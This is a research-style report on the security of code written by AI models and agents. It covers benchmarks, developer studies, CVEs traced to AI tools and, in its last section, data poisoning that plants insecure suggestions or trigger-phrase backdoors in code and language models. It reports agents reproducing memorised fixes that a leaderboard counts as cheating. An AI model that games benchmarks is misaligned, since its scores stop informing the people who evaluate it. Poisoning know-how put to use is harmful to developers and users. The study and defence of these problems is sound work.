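A static scanner that makes the same mistakes in every round distorts the level of the scores but not the trend. It could distort the trend if newer models protect their code in ways it doesn't recognise, but nobody has published a comparison of static scans and attacks on the same programs from successive models. On log injection, at least, the two methods give similar results, and models nearly always fail both Veracode's scans and CWEval's attacks.

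Veracode checks the code's syntax but not whether it works, so even `login_never` could pass. Leaked solutions in the training data may have inflated newer models' results on CWEval, but they should also have helped with log injection, where those models did not improve.

### The newest models

The 32-model study offers no evidence about Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or any GPT-6 model, including GPT-6 Astra. It left out Claude because Cannavale and colleagues had already covered Claude Sonnet. Veracode's October round is more recent, and its results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol make it hard to argue that the whole field has stalled, though both models still failed 27% of the tasks. A separate result for log injection would make higher scores from stronger models more informative, because a model can now score 73% overall while failing nearly all the log injection tasks.

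## Security of code that agents write in real projects

Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling lights, locks and other devices in a house, once let anyone on the network read its error log, which could contain sensitive data. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) explains that one file published the log as a static file, another checked whether visitors had logged in, and the code that delivered static files skipped that check. Each piece did its own job, so a programmer could see the vulnerability only by knowing how the pieces worked together.

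Other flaws come from requirements that nobody stated. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the part of a Python library that keeps a visitor logged in by restoring their session from a cookie. The agent's code read the session's creation time and maximum age but never compared them, so someone who had stolen a cookie months earlier could still use it.

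A test on a single short function leaves little room for such mistakes. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks from complete applications and large codebases.

### Attacking a complete backend

A backend is the part of a web application that runs on the server, stores data and answers requests from browsers. In BaxBench, a benchmark from 2025, a model gets a description of a backend and the requests it must answer, and writes the program from scratch. It combines 28 descriptions with 14 frameworks, libraries that provide the basic structure of a web application. According to Wang and colleagues, who used BaxBench to test SecureVibe, the resulting 392 tasks cover six programming languages and 13 types of flaw.

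The testers start the finished backend and send it requests, some as an ordinary user and some as an attacker. Suppose the task is a service for private notes. In a functional test, they could register alice, save a note for her and read it back. In an attack, they could log in as bob and request alice's note by its number. If the backend checks that bob has logged in but not that the note is his, it passes the functional test but the attack succeeds.

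OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original tests, wrote correct backends for 62% of the tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct backends. Models had more trouble with less popular frameworks, perhaps because they had seen less code that used them. The models tested were current in early 2025, so these results are a poor guide to how newer models would score.

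A follow-up, AutoBaxBench, added 40 automatically generated application descriptions. Some involve only one type of request, and others are harder than most of the originals. Models showed the same trends on these tasks, which makes it less likely that the original results came from an unusual choice of applications.

### How SusVibes turns old fixes into new tasks

Most professional programming involves changing existing software. SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 186 tasks of this kind from 100 open-source Python projects. The codebases average 236,000 lines in 1,186 files, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

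One task comes from Django, a popular web framework, and concerns a function that compares a password with the scrambled version in the database. The comparison is deliberately slow, to hinder attackers who try many passwords. However, some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners log in through another service. In simplified form, here are two ways to handle them:

```python
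def verify_fast(password, stored, hasher):
    if password is None or not usable(stored):
        return False
    return hasher.verify(password, stored)

def verify_steady(password, stored, hasher):
    if password is None or not usable(stored):
        hasher.scramble("dummy")   # ignore the result
        return False
    return hasher.verify(password, stored)
```

Both functions always return the same answer. Django takes as long as a real password check when a username doesn't exist, but `verify_fast` returns immediately when an account exists without a usable password. An attacker who times the responses can therefore learn that the account exists and target its owner, for instance with deceptive emails. `verify_steady` prevents this by doing an otherwise unnecessary calculation that takes about as long as a real check.

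Zhao and colleagues built each task as follows:

1. They found a commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed a vulnerability. They started with about 20,000 records of such fixes and kept those in Python projects where the developers had also changed the tests.
2. They took the tests that the developers had added with the fix as candidate security tests.
3. They went back to the version just before the fix, which still had the flaw, and used its existing tests as functional tests.
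4. A coding agent deleted the vulnerable feature, in this case the password check, along with some of the surrounding code.
5. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature, with instructions not to mention security. A further agent checked that the request justified every line of the secure solution. If it didn't, the researchers deleted more code and tried again.
6. They ran the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail, the vulnerable version had to pass only the functional tests, and the fixed version had to pass everything.

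The agent being tested gets the incomplete codebase and the request. It can read files, run commands and revise its work for up to 200 steps. The researchers then run both sets of tests on the result.

A security test that came with a fix may reject solutions that differ from the original developer's but are just as safe. Five software engineering experts therefore reviewed the tests. They judged that 6.5% were tied to the original code and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. After the experts revised the tests, 186 of 200 tasks remained.

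### Working code with the old flaw

The most successful pair in the original experiments was Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent, an open-source program that connects a model to coding tools. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. The share of its working solutions that were vulnerable follows from these two figures:

```text
(57.0 − 11.8) / 57.0 = 0.793, or 79.3%
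```

That is about 84 of 106 working solutions. In the Django task, this pair wrote the equivalent of `verify_fast`. The agents had received a general reminder to follow good security practice, and naming the exact type of flaw helped only a little.

One might expect working code to be less secure when a feature spans several files. Zhao and colleagues report results by the number of files in the reference solution, for four models with SWE-agent. Converting their percentages into counts and adding up the models gives this:

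| Files in the reference solution | Attempts | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 520 | 204 | 58 | 28% |
| Two or more | 224 | 45 | 10 | 22% |

The share of attempts that work falls from 39% to 20%. Security among the working solutions falls much less, and the difference could easily be due to chance because the second row has only 45 working solutions. On this evidence, the main difficulty with features that span several files is getting them to work. Even when the agent has to edit only one file, a flaw can depend on several, as in the Django task.

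The comparison between models is also uncertain because it covers few tasks. Zhao and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro the most secure of the four because, on tasks that all four solved, 30.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But Gemini solved at most 37 tasks with any of the three agent programs.

### Newer models on the same kind of task

The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard based on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. The agents it tests write features without being told about the old flaws, so the scores reflect how securely they write new code more than how well they repair known vulnerabilities.

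Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* includes Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent as a starting point for comparison. Compagna reports the score for Fable 5.1, and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) adds three more models. The newest result is in Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. In the table, Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, Codex is OpenAI's coding agent (not its 2021 model of the same name), and Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent.

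| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

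Endor Labs leaves out tasks with overly strict tests, and its percentages imply that 179 tasks count towards the score. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore solved 14 of them securely and Fable 5.1 solved 67, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only six tasks, which doesn't establish which is better because each attempted each task only once.

Fable 5.1 with Claude Code was the only pair on the leaderboard to solve the Home Assistant task securely. Before editing anything, the agent read the login check and the code for static files and noted that "static paths bypass the view auth check". It then served the log through a route that required a login.

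Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, points out that a team using Fable 5.1 would have 156 working solutions and would need to check them all to find the 67 that were secure. The run cost $672, and Haynes estimates that reviewing the solutions, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, would cost about $7,800.

The agent program also affects the score. When Endor Labs ran the original Fable 5 in both programs, 29% of its results were working and secure with Cursor, compared with 19% with Claude Code. Each score therefore reflects the combination of a model and a program, and some of the progress in the table may come from better programs.

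### Remembered fixes

The fixes behind SusVibes are public, so a model may reproduce one from its training data. Endor Labs looks for signs of this, such as a long comment that matches the original developers' comment word for word, or a CVE number that appears nowhere in the codebase. It then uses a language model to review the suspicious solutions, and counts confirmed cases of recall or other cheating as failures.

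The correction can change the results a great deal. Endor Labs initially gave Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code a score of 23.5%, but the corrected leaderboard lists 14.5%. Opus 5 fell from 46.4% to 32.4%, while Fable 5.1 fell only from 41.3% to 37.4%. Without the correction, Opus 5 would have ranked ahead of Fable 5.1.

However, counting a remembered solution as a failure is harsh, because the model might have solved the task anyway. Without the tasks on which a working solution was disqualified for this reason, Opus 5 securely solved 58 of 146 tasks (39.7%) and Fable 5.1 securely solved 67 of 167 (40.1%), which is practically a tie.

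The same problem affects Fable 5.2, for which Endor Labs removed 63 solutions. Endor Labs describes Fable 5.2 as level with Fable 5.1 on security, and their scores are almost the same. But 57% of the working solutions that it still counted for Fable 5.2 were secure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. The totals don't show whether this is because the newer model writes safer code or because the tasks it hadn't memorized were easier to solve securely.

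Ilya Kabanov's July 2026 study of four models, which Checkmarx funded, is broadly consistent with these results. Lagonsin reported that 83% to 95% of each model's answers worked, and that 24% to 36% both worked and were secure. These ranges imply that between 57% and 75% of each model's working answers contained the targeted flaw. Some of the tasks came from SusVibes, so the study is only partly independent of the Endor Labs results.

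### Going back to when the flaw appeared

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make two criticisms of SusVibes in *SecureVibeBench*. First, SusVibes uses the version of the code just before a fix, which may be much later than the version in which the flaw first appeared, so the agent works with different code and towards a different goal from the developer who made the mistake. Second, SusVibes tests only for the historical flaw, not for any new ones the agent adds.

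To find when each flaw was introduced, the researchers first identified a likely commit through a quick analysis of the project's history. They then tested the versions before and after that commit with a program designed to trigger the flaw. If the program triggered it only in the later version, they had found the right commit. This was possible for only 254 of 4,993 vulnerabilities, and further checks left 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects. All the tasks involve memory-safety flaws, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

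Each solution gets one of four labels:

- **Incorrect:** its behaviour differs from the reference solution's in at least one of the project's tests.
- **Correct but vulnerable:** it works, but the historical flaw is still there.
- **Correct but suspicious:** it works without the historical flaw, but the scanner Semgrep reports a new risk.
- **Correct and secure:** it works, and neither check finds a problem.

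The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure solutions for 25 of 105 tasks (23.8%). Its solutions to another 53.3% were incorrect. Of its 49 working solutions, 24 were vulnerable or suspicious. That is a lower failure rate than in the original SusVibes results, but the languages, flaws and models all differ.

Code labeled "suspicious" is often harmless. When Chen, Huang and colleagues examined 120 flagged programs by hand, about 11% were vulnerable, 39% were risky under certain conditions, and half were harmless. Human code also triggers warnings, so the share of all solutions labeled suspicious fell from 4.9% to 2.6% when the researchers compared the scanner's findings with those for the human reference solution.

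### RealSec-bench and cryptography

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on writing 105 functions from 30 Java projects, working from descriptions. The models did not work as agents, so they could not explore the project or run its tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced working code most often, in 16% of its first attempts. For every model, fewer than 6% of first attempts both worked and were secure.

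Security was worst in the category for cryptography and web security, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code worked 39% of the time but was almost never secure. By contrast, Veracode found in 2026 that models passed about 87% of its tests for weak encryption.

Part of the difference may be because the models in RealSec-bench are older. The sample is also small. Broken encryption algorithms and missing protection against forged web requests, two of the main flaws in the category, account for only about seven tasks each.

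The functional tests could be another reason, because they come from projects whose own code has the flaw. A test might expect the output of a weak encryption algorithm, so a secure solution would fail it. SusVibes avoids this problem because every task has a human solution that passes both sets of tests. The result is therefore a warning about cryptography in existing projects, but it doesn't establish that current agents nearly always get it wrong.

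A simpler explanation for RealSec-bench's overall score is that 56% of its tasks involve log injection, which models rarely avoid even in short functions, and that most of the generated code didn't work.

### Can past human mistakes represent ordinary programming?

SusVibes and SecureVibeBench include only tasks for which a human developer once wrote insecure code, so the original human solutions would score zero for security on both. An agent that scores 37% has avoided many mistakes that people made, but this doesn't show that the agent writes more secure code than people do, because the benchmarks leave out all the cases in which people wrote secure code.

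Suppose developers add 1,000 features and leave a vulnerability in 20 of them. On a benchmark made from those 20, an agent leaves the same flaw in 12. If the agent also leaves a vulnerability in 1% of the other 980 features, it produces about 22 vulnerable features in total, roughly as many as the developers. If it leaves one in 5% of them, the total is 61, about three times as many as the developers. Its benchmark score is the same in both cases because the benchmark doesn't include those 980 features.

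Zhao and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that real mistakes represent real-world security pitfalls better than artificial ones do, and that success on tasks based on real mistakes reflects progress towards secure code in real projects. Chen, Huang and colleagues go further and argue that a fair test must put an agent in the same situation in which a person made the mistake, to show whether the agent repeats it or makes a new one.

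This is a good answer to the complaint that benchmark tasks are artificial. It also supports using the scores to track progress, since an agent that stops repeating known mistakes has meaningfully improved. But it doesn't answer the objection about frequency, because a figure such as 57% vulnerable applies to features that were hard enough to secure that a developer failed. The rate across all the features an agent writes could be much lower.

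The selection may also leave out some risks. A flaw that agents often introduce but people rarely do is unlikely to appear in a collection of human mistakes. In SecureVibeBench, the scanner's warnings about the agents' code covered 16 types of flaw, compared with 11 in the original vulnerabilities, though many warnings were false alarms. SusVibes also includes only flaws that somebody found and fixed with a suitable test, and fewer than 1% of the initial records became tasks.

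To compare agents with people, researchers would need to pick features without knowing whether the original code was secure, have both groups write them, and attack all the results in the same way. Most features might have no vulnerability in either version, so such a study would need far more than 186 tasks.

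## What developers catch and what reaches released software

Benchmarks score code as the model writes it. In ordinary work, developers can test, change or discard the code before release. Researchers have studied this step by watching people program with and without an AI assistant, and by searching public projects for AI-written code.

### Two early experiments

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. A random 33 of them could use an assistant built on Codex, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The researchers then judged by hand whether each answer was secure:

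| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to an SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the smaller group had so few people that each one changes its result by seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and controlled for experience, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, although they call the difference significant in their abstract.

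One of the most quoted results is also uncertain. In the paper's text, 36% of answers written with the assistant were open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those written without it. But the paper's table lists the second figure as 21%, which is three people instead of one. If the table is right, the p-value rises from 0.041 to about 0.3, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C. Half the students had a Codex autocompletion tool. Three researchers read all the submissions together and marked the security flaws. They counted a flaw as severe if its type was on a public list of the 25 most dangerous.

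Among functions that compiled, students with the tool left more severe flaws per function than the others (2.21 versus 2.09), but slightly fewer per line of code. Sandoval and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 10% higher with the tool. They could rule out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for those that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

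The two results conflict less than they seem to. Perry's Python tasks often depended on one decision, such as which encryption library to use, so a person who accepted the assistant's first choice could fail the whole task. The shopping list program required careful memory handling in almost every function, and the students made many memory errors themselves. Those with the tool typed 60% of their group's code and introduced 63% of its flaws. Perry's only C task showed no clear harm either. The experiments also measured security differently, since one counted secure answers and the other counted flaws in code that was rarely free of them.

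### Professional developers with Copilot

Both experiments used Codex-era models, and most participants were students. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each developer did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and a different one without it. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which grants access without giving the program the user's password.

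Copilot greatly helped developers write working programs. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers got a working program with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But nobody in either group wrote a fully secure program for either task. In the connection task, for example, every developer left out the check that the certificate belongs to the intended server. An attacker with a valid certificate for another site could therefore intercept the connection and read the traffic.

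No developer in the study achieved full security, so the results can't show whether Copilot made it more or less likely. The developers also rarely noticed the problem. The researchers had told them that security would count, yet only two of the 44 deliberately mentioned it to Copilot, other than by copying the task's wording. In 88 self-ratings after the tasks, developers called their solution insecure 11 times. They did so less often with Copilot (3 times) than without it (8 times), but the difference was not statistically significant.

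In one of the two exceptions, a developer told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that accepted any certificate. Copilot fixed the flaw when asked to double-check the code. In the other, a developer asked for a security review of a working OAuth program and received sensible advice about storing credentials, but finished without acting on it.

Copilot ran on GPT-4o in this experiment, so the results provide little evidence about how securely current models write code. The findings about developers' behaviour may stay relevant for longer, because a better model doesn't by itself give developers a reason to ask about hostname checks.

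### Why convincing code gets less checking

Overreliance, which both OpenAI and Khlaaf and colleagues listed as a risk, means trusting a model's output more than its quality justifies. Even careful developers can over-rely on generated code. One participant in Perry's study asked the assistant for code to sign messages, added a missing import statement, wrote tests, and submitted the program once it passed them. The participant checked carefully that the program worked but did not check whether it was secure, and it was not.

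Developers quickly learn when a program is broken because it usually prints an error, but a security hole usually gives no sign. People therefore judge security by what they can see, such as tidy code or a familiar library. A participant who trusted the assistant explained, "it used library functions."

Perry and colleagues found that, on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure answers trusted it more. On the folder task, their average trust was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those who wrote secure answers. Trust may not have caused the insecure answers, because people who know about file-path attacks may both trust the assistant less and write more secure code. Knowledge seemed to matter on the SQL task, where people without security experience copied 25% of the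 assistant's outputs and people with it copied 7%.

A better model can make the problem worse by giving reviewers less practice at finding vulnerabilities. In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 100 changes contain a vulnerability and an alert reviewer catches 80% of them, so four get through. If a new model cuts the number of vulnerable changes to 5 but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20%, four still get through, and weaker review has cancelled the gain from the safer model.

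*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) examines such habits through interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, including some who learned to program before AI tools were common and some who have always used them. It argues that assistants may change how developers think about security as well as the code they produce. The sample is too small to measure that change, though it is useful for describing it.

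Developers actively supervise coding agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, even in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification only about 3% of the time. However, users can object only to problems they notice, and a missing permission check gives no visible sign that anything is wrong.

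### AI-written code on GitHub

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied 733 pieces of code that developers of public projects had attributed to Copilot or two similar tools. Scanners reported weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python pieces and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. Unlike the Copilot suggestions that Pearce and colleagues tested, this code had already been through whatever checking its developers did. But the study did not include human-written code for comparison.

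Many coding agents sign their commits, which made much larger studies possible. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 302,600 signed commits from 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). The researchers scanned the changed files before and after each commit and attributed a problem to the commit only if the problem was new and on a line the commit had changed.

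The AI-written commits introduced 22,687 security issues, about one and a half times as many as they fixed. These issues came from only 1.7% of the commits. Many were risky patterns that nobody could exploit yet. In a manual check of 99 reported issues of all kinds, about 14% were false alarms.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each problem in the project's latest version and found that 22.7% were still there. This figure covers all issues, 89% of which concerned style and maintenance, so it is a poor estimate of how long security flaws last. Problems also count as gone when somebody deletes the code for an unrelated reason.

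*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 675 proposed security-related changes. Semgrep found at least one new problem in 104 of them (15.4%). The most common problem was an inefficient regular expression, the same kind of weakness as in `find_regex`. Security work can evidently introduce new flaws, although some of these changes were never accepted.

All these studies depend on visible signs of AI use, which are a poor measure of total use. *LLMVul* (2026) found such signs in only 2.2% of 321,000 commits from projects with C and C++ code, whereas GitHub attributed more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 to agents. The two numbers measure different things, but much AI-written code clearly carries no label.

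Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, warn that developers may disclose only the uses they consider acceptable to admit. Labels can also overstate AI's role in writing code. Of the 32,651 commits, pull requests and issues that seemed to involve Copilot, 21,933 were pull requests whose descriptions it had written, and it may have written none of the code in them.

### Tracing a CVE to an AI tool

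A CVE is stronger evidence of a real flaw than a scanner warning. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tries to find the CVEs and similar public advisories for which an AI tool wrote the vulnerable code. According to the project's description of Vibe Security Radar, the process works roughly like this:

1. Software collects public security advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
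2. It takes the lines that the fix changed and searches the project's history for the commit that wrote them.
3. It checks that earlier commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. A language model reads the fix to understand the vulnerability, then judges whether the earlier commit really caused it.

The last step matters because a commit can change a vulnerable file without causing the flaw. For example, an agent might only have renamed a variable.

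Georgia Tech's April 2026 announcement, *Bad Vibes*, reports 74 confirmed cases, 14 of critical severity and 25 of high severity. The project's site lists 78, with coverage ending on 24 March. About 18 of the 74 date from 2025. InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

The true number is certainly higher. The Radar had scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace a fix for only 24% of them, and it mostly cannot cover closed-source products. Developers can also remove an AI tool's signature. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent program that seems to be largely vibe-coded. It has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only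 about 20. Zhao estimates that the real total is five to ten times the number detected.

That would mean roughly 370 to 740 cases, though an estimate based on projects like OpenClaw may not apply to more conventional software. OpenClaw also accounts for about a quarter of the confirmed cases. If researchers examined this one popular project unusually closely in early 2026, they would have raised the total count for AI-written code.

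The count also can't be turned into a reliable rate. Dividing 74 by all the advisories scanned would treat every untraceable case as human-written, which Zhao warns against. Nobody knows how many lines of AI-written code were in use either, so the sharp rise to March can't establish that this code became less secure. More people were using agents, and a vulnerability reported in March may be months old. The Radar is better evidence that specific flaws reached released software than of how often this happens.

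### Comparison with human programmers

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) recreated situations in which people had written vulnerable C and C++ code and let Copilot complete the code instead. Copilot repeated the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and wrote the later, fixed version about 25% of the time. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

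As in SusVibes, however, the comparison favours Copilot because it includes only cases where people had written vulnerable code. When Copilot reproduced one of the two known versions, it produced the vulnerable one 57% of the time. Of all its answers, 42% matched neither version and may have contained different flaws.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran a fairer test, comparing similar amounts of code from people and three AI models, and found that the human code was the most secure. In Python, for example, a scanner reported possible command injection 13,419 times in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 times in the human code. But no developer had reviewed the AI code before it was scanned.

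Two 2026 studies of code that developers had kept reached opposite results. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep on the commits from their recorded sessions. Commits in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 when the agent and the user both contributed and 0.12 when the user wrote everything.

This comparison may make vibe coding look worse than it is, because the human figure is odd. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the added lines, although they came from 41% of the sessions. The human-only commits must therefore have been much larger on average. Some may have included large blocks of data or copied files, which would lower the number of findings per line even if people programmed no more carefully. Developers may also have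 given the agents riskier tasks.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, made a more careful comparison. They searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They then matched that code with human code of similar length, in the same language and project, that predated the project's first sign of AI use. The AI code had 10.04 security alerts per 1,000 lines, and the human code had 13.56.

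This comparison is better designed because matching within a project removes many differences between projects, but its sample is less typical of current practice. Most of the code came from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a developer who pastes in one function and credits the source may well have read it. Many of Baumann's users left nearly everything to an agent. AI code may be about as secure as human code when developers handle it in small, visible pieces, and less secure otherwise. Testing this would require matching agent-written commits with human code as well.

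The absolute rates should not be compared across studies. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports one flaw per 1,739 lines of Python from Copilot, or about 0.6 per 1,000 lines, which is less than a tenth of Mao's rate for AI code. A gap that large probably comes more from the scanners and their settings than from the programmers.

### Flaws per line and flaws in total

Even if AI code has no more flaws per line, an organisation that produces much more of it can end up with more flaws. The experiment by Sandoval and colleagues separates the two effects neatly, because both groups had 29 students:

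| | Without the tool | With the tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 139 | 204 | 1.47 |
| Severe flaws per function | 2.09 | 2.21 | 1.06 |
| Severe flaws in total | 290 | 451 | 1.56 |

The total rose by 56%, almost entirely because the students with the tool finished more functions. The paper's headline result is about the rate, which hardly changed, but whoever defends the finished software also cares about the total.

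The increase overstates the harm, because the assignment required those functions and the other students would eventually have had to write them too, presumably with similar flaws. The concern is more serious when AI makes code so easy to produce that people build software they would otherwise have done without. A program that doesn't work is unlikely to reach users, but in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs from 10 to 20, and all of them were insecure.

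The same arithmetic applies to the most favourable comparison with human code. At the rates that Mao and colleagues measured, AI code had 26% fewer alerts per line. A team that switched entirely from human to AI code would lose that advantage once it produced 35% more code than before:

```text
13.56 / 10.04 = 1.35
```

Sandoval and colleagues saw no sign that their students used the time AI saved them to look for flaws. In the projects that Liu and colleagues followed, the number of unresolved issues from AI-written commits grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Most were not security issues, and the number probably grew mainly because there were more AI-written commits.

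### Two flaws that put private data at risk

One of the security flaws Liu and colleagues describe was in Data Formulator, an open-source data analysis program from Microsoft. Copilot added a backend function that took a database table's name from the user's request and inserted it directly into an SQL query. An attacker who controlled the name might have been able to read data they were not supposed to see. The flaw stayed in the project for several weeks, until the maintainer rewrote that part of the code.

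This is the same mistake as in `login_joined`, but the same remedy doesn't work. A database accepts a question mark as a placeholder for a value, such as a password, but not for a table name. The program has to check the name against a list of tables the user may read. A developer who has only learned to use placeholders might try one, get an error, and go back to joining strings. A reviewer would have caught the flaw by asking where the name came from, and a routine scan could have flagged it before release, since Liu and colleagues used a scanner to look for such patterns.

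The Radar lists the other case, CVE-2026-32890, as critical and links it to Claude Code. The vulnerability affected Anchorr, a program that works with the chat service Discord. Anchorr's settings page has a menu for matching Discord users to accounts, and an ordinary Discord user could get a script into that menu. Judging by the short public description, when an administrator opened the page, their browser ran the script with the administrator's rights, and the script could then request Anchorr's configuration and send the attacker all the program's secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

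Reviewers could have stopped this by asking whether the menu displayed text from strangers safely, or why the server sent complete secrets to a browser. Fixing the second problem would have limited the damage even if reviewers had missed the first. A functional test would probably have missed both problems.

Neither account reports that anyone stole data. Zhao says in Georgia Tech's announcement that the vulnerabilities the team found lead to breaches, but the announcement names no breach. He advises people who release AI-written code to "review it the way you'd review a junior developer's pull request", with special attention to authentication and to input handling, where both of these flaws occurred.

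## What insecure or poisoned training data does to a model

Models pick up some flaws from public code by accident, but an attacker can also plant examples in the training data to teach a model a behaviour the attacker wants, which is called data poisoning. When developers fine-tune models (train them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on insecure code, some models also start giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming.

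### Planted flaws in code completion

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) gave the first demonstration on code models in *You Autocomplete Me*, a year before Codex. They attacked two autocompletion models, one based on GPT-2. They wanted each model to suggest an insecure option whenever a programmer faced a particular security choice, and to behave normally otherwise.

If the training files often show an insecure option after a certain kind of line, the model becomes more likely to suggest that option after similar lines. An attacker can cause this without access to the model or the victim's computer and only needs a way to get files into the training collection. Developers often fill these collections with popular GitHub projects, but people can fake popularity, so it is poor evidence that a project is trustworthy.

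With the GPT-2 model, poisoned training data changed the top suggestion as follows:

| Insecure option | Top suggestion before | Top suggestion after |
|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 0% | 100% |
| An outdated protocol for secure connections | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| Too few rounds of scrambling when deriving a key from a password | 0.6% | 77.4% |

The model's general accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the attack. The other model was harder to poison, and its confidence in ECB stayed close to zero.

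Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the effect to the files of one project or developer. This only partly worked when they could do nothing but add training files. The GPT-2 model ranked ECB first in about half of the targeted files, but also in 22% of the others. Altering the model itself, as an attacker at a company that hosts it might, raised the first figure to 74% and cut the second to 0.3%.

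The researchers tested two defences that look for training files to which the model reacts unusually. In the best result, one defence caught every poisoned file but also flagged 17.8% of the clean ones. With a million clean files, a developer would have to discard or inspect 178,000 of them to remove the roughly 800 poisoned files used in this attack. In other cases, the defences flagged most of the clean files and still missed some poisoned ones.

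A defender who knows what to look for has easier options, such as searching the training files for an unusual number of references to one insecure setting. Scanning the model's output also helps, because a scanner that detects ECB works whether the model learned it from an attacker or a careless programmer. Neither method works well for a flaw that leaves no recognisable pattern.

### The number of poisoned documents

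Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. The size of an attack is therefore better measured by that number than by its share of the training data. Researchers used to measure the share, which implied that large models were fairly safe, because even 0.1% of an enormous collection is more text than most attackers could plant.

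The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and larger models generally got more data. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. In this case, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish.

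At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny and shrinking share of the standard training sets:

```text
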